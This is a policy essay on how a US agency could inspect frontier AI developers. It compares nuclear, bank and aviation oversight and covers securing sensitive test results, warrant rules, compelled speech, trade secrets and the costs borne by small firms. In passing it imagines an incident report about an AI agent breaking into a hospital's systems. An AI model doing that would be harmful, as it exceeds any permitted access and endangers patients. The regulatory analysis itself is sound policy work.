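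The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules come closest to granting the access an AI examiner would want. A plant must give inspectors an office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. By contrast, the researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring system were escorted.

Even so, in March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the reactor's cooling water. The Commission had known about the leaks but had not recognised how serious they were. Months earlier its staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the Commission let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to spare the company expense. The company had also misled the Commission, and later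 agreed to pay $28 million.

JPMorgan Chase traders in London built up a huge position in complex derivatives. A Senate investigation found that the bank left figures on this portfolio out of its regular reports and didn't tell the examiners when the portfolio grew about tenfold in 2011. The examiners didn't follow up on the missing figures or on repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits. An AI agency could make the same mistake even with dozens of people on site. Forms with fixed questions would help, because a blank answer is easier to notice than an omission from a long report.

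Aviation oversight depends much more on the manufacturer. The FAA lets companies appoint some of their own engineers to check designs on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself.

On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and later changed it to act in many more situations. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived, about this change, the FAA officials responsible for training requirements, though a jury acquitted the one pilot who stood trial. Airline manuals left out the software, which contributed to two crashes.

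Like Boeing's appointed engineers, the internal teams in the September White House accord would check their own employer, but unlike them, they would not report to any agency. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would at least work for a different company. The MAX also shows that a review of a modified design should cover the whole system, not just the new part.

Of the three, the nuclear system seems the best model for AI. With so few developers, the government could afford a resident team at each, and limits on how long an inspector stays would reduce the chance of divided loyalties. But most evidence of an AI failure is in logs rather than in something an inspector can see, like a leaking pipe at a nuclear plant, so residents would need their own search access to the logs and colleagues at headquarters who could interpret what they found.

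Nuclear plants also need a licence to operate. An AI agency without licensing powers would need substantial fines to get the same attention from managers.

### Information worth stealing

An agency that collected everything from every developer would be a better target for theft than any single company. Model weights are valuable and easy to carry. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

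Test results can be dangerous even without the weights. Someone who obtained a report on how to get around a model's safeguards could use it until the developer fixed the problem, and a list of unpatched software flaws that a model has found could be used to attack other people. If the agency kept such lists for five companies, one break-in could expose them all.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines national banks, disclosed in 2025 that intruders had been reading some of its officials' email. The intruders had had access since 2023, and the messages included highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then limited what they sent the regulator electronically. A similar breach at an AI agency could make even honest developers reluctant to share information.

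The agency could reduce the danger by examining most sensitive material on the developer's premises and keeping only its conclusions.

| Material | Where to examine it | What the agency could keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | On the developer's servers | A hash of the weights |
| Ways around safeguards | On the developer's premises, or in a classified facility if they concern weapons | The type of weakness, its severity and the date of the fix |
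| Unpatched flaws in other companies' software | With the developer, which should warn the owners of the software | The number of flaws and how long repairs took |
| Agents' logs and transcripts | On the developer's premises | A hash, with short extracts as evidence |
| Forms and incident reports | At the agency | The full documents, encrypted and separated by company |

A developer that keeps its own logs could delete or edit them. A daily hash of the logs would reveal any later change, but it can't prevent deletion or show that the logs were complete when hashed. The law should therefore also require the developer to keep the logs for several years and penalise it if they disappear.

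Classified tests are the main exception, because the government won't want to leave secret knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons at a company. It is safer to run these tests in a secure government facility and erase the copy of the model afterwards.

### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical company refused to let a workplace safety inspector into the parts of its premises closed to the public. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. An agency can get one without evidence of a crime by showing that it chose the business under a neutral inspection plan, such as one that covers every large developer once a year.

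*New York v. Burger* (1987) allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries if the government has a substantial interest, needs the inspections to serve it, and limits their time, place and scope. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels.

Whether frontier AI could become the fifth closely regulated industry is untested. The government could argue that frontier AI poses a clear and significant risk to the public, whereas *Patel* noted that running a hotel does not. Developers could answer that their industry has almost no federal rules and so is not closely regulated. Congress could avoid most of this dispute by giving developers a quick way to challenge an inspection before a judge and letting the agency seek a warrant if a developer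 refuses entry. The agency could order the developer to preserve its records in the meantime.

The Fourth Amendment can also apply when the government uses a private party to conduct a search. In a 1989 case on drug tests for railway workers, the Supreme Court treated private companies' tests as government searches because federal rules had strongly encouraged them. A developer might cite that case to object to giving an IVO compulsory access to its files, though no court has considered the question.

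An agency can demand documents much more easily. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a demand is generally lawful if the agency has authority to make it, the request is clear enough, and the information is reasonably relevant. Most of the forms and incident reports in the bills should meet this standard.

Customers' conversations with a model are more sensitive. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search when they used a warrant to get phone location data from Google (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The case was about police and phone users, not the inspection of companies, but people may tell an AI model things more private than their location. That is another reason for an agency to ask for totals, and to get a warrant when it needs to identify someone.

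### Compelled speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) makes it fairly easy for the government to require factual, uncontroversial statements in advertising. A statement of how much compute a developer used seems similar, though a safety report is not an advertisement. An opinion on how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is harder to describe as an uncontroversial fact.

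Two California cases from 2024 show the difficulty. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court sided with the owner of the social network X against a law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court sided with technology companies against a duty to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, even though those assessments would have stayed confidential.

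Both laws concerned what people could say and see online, so they differ from a rule about whether a model can break into computers. A court might treat an AI safety report more like a chemical company's safety data, but nobody knows yet. Congress would therefore be wise to put factual questions first (which tests the developer ran, when, and with what results) and to write the law so that the duty to answer them survives if a court strikes down the duty to give an opinion.

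Trade secrets raise a different problem because the Constitution treats them as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected when the government used and disclosed its research data. The Supreme Court held that there was no taking if the company had submitted the data knowing that the law allowed such use and disclosure. But the government might have to pay compensation if it had broken a promise of confidentiality. An AI law should therefore specify, before developers file anything, what the agency may publish.

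Even if companies know in advance that the government may publish their most valuable secrets, publication may still be a taking of their property. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to reveal the ingredients of each cigarette brand and allowed the state to publish them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court struck the requirement down as a taking, even though the companies knew the terms. A rule that forced developers to publish their training methods would face the same objection, while requiring a confidential report to an agency is legally much safer. In December 2025, the AI company xAI made both speech and property arguments in a lawsuit against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

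Confidential reports also need protection from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made this exemption easier to use. A South Dakota newspaper had requested each store's food stamp revenue. The Supreme Court ruled that the figures were exempt because stores normally kept them private and had given them to the government under an assurance of privacy. Businesses no longer had to prove that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm.

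Most unpublished test results and security details would probably qualify, and a separate law makes it a crime for federal employees to leak trade secrets. But an incident report may contain facts that aren't commercial, such as the name of a hospital whose systems an AI agent broke into. Congress could write a specific exemption for AI reports, as it has for bank examinations. An exemption would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the agency was doing its job, so it should have an expiry date and should not cover basic facts such as the number of inspections.

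Developers and their allies will probably go to court whatever Congress writes. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), has warned that overly restrictive rules "may invite legal challenge", Broadband Breakfast reported. Bullock notes that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague laws. Undefined phrases such as "loss of control" are therefore a legal risk as well as a practical one.

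### Would monitoring protect the largest companies?

Opponents of regulation argue that it favours companies already big enough to afford it. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of annual AI spending for a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 1.5% for one that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion over three years.

Delay could hurt a smaller developer even more. If a review holds up a new model for two months, a large company can keep selling its older models and other products. A company with one promising model may have nothing else to sell, and its investors may not wait. The large company will also have people who know the agency's staff and procedures, and it can book scarce evaluators in advance.

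The bill's supporters reply that tying coverage to large research spending spares smaller innovators the red tape, as one of them says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. This is a good answer for most startups, but a weaker one for a serious challenger to OpenAI or Anthropic, which would cross the spending threshold just as it began to compete with them.

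CCIA's chief economist calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the association's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of almost no use for working out the cost of monitoring a few developers.

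Congress could make the burden fairer without exempting dangerous models. An annual levy of 0.2% of AI spending would cost the smaller developer in the example about $670,000 and the larger one $20 million. The agency could assign evaluators so that the biggest companies couldn't reserve them all. It could also give new entrants standard forms and early advice, and review their models during training. The smaller developer would still feel the cost more, but a model that can help someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous when a small company makes it.
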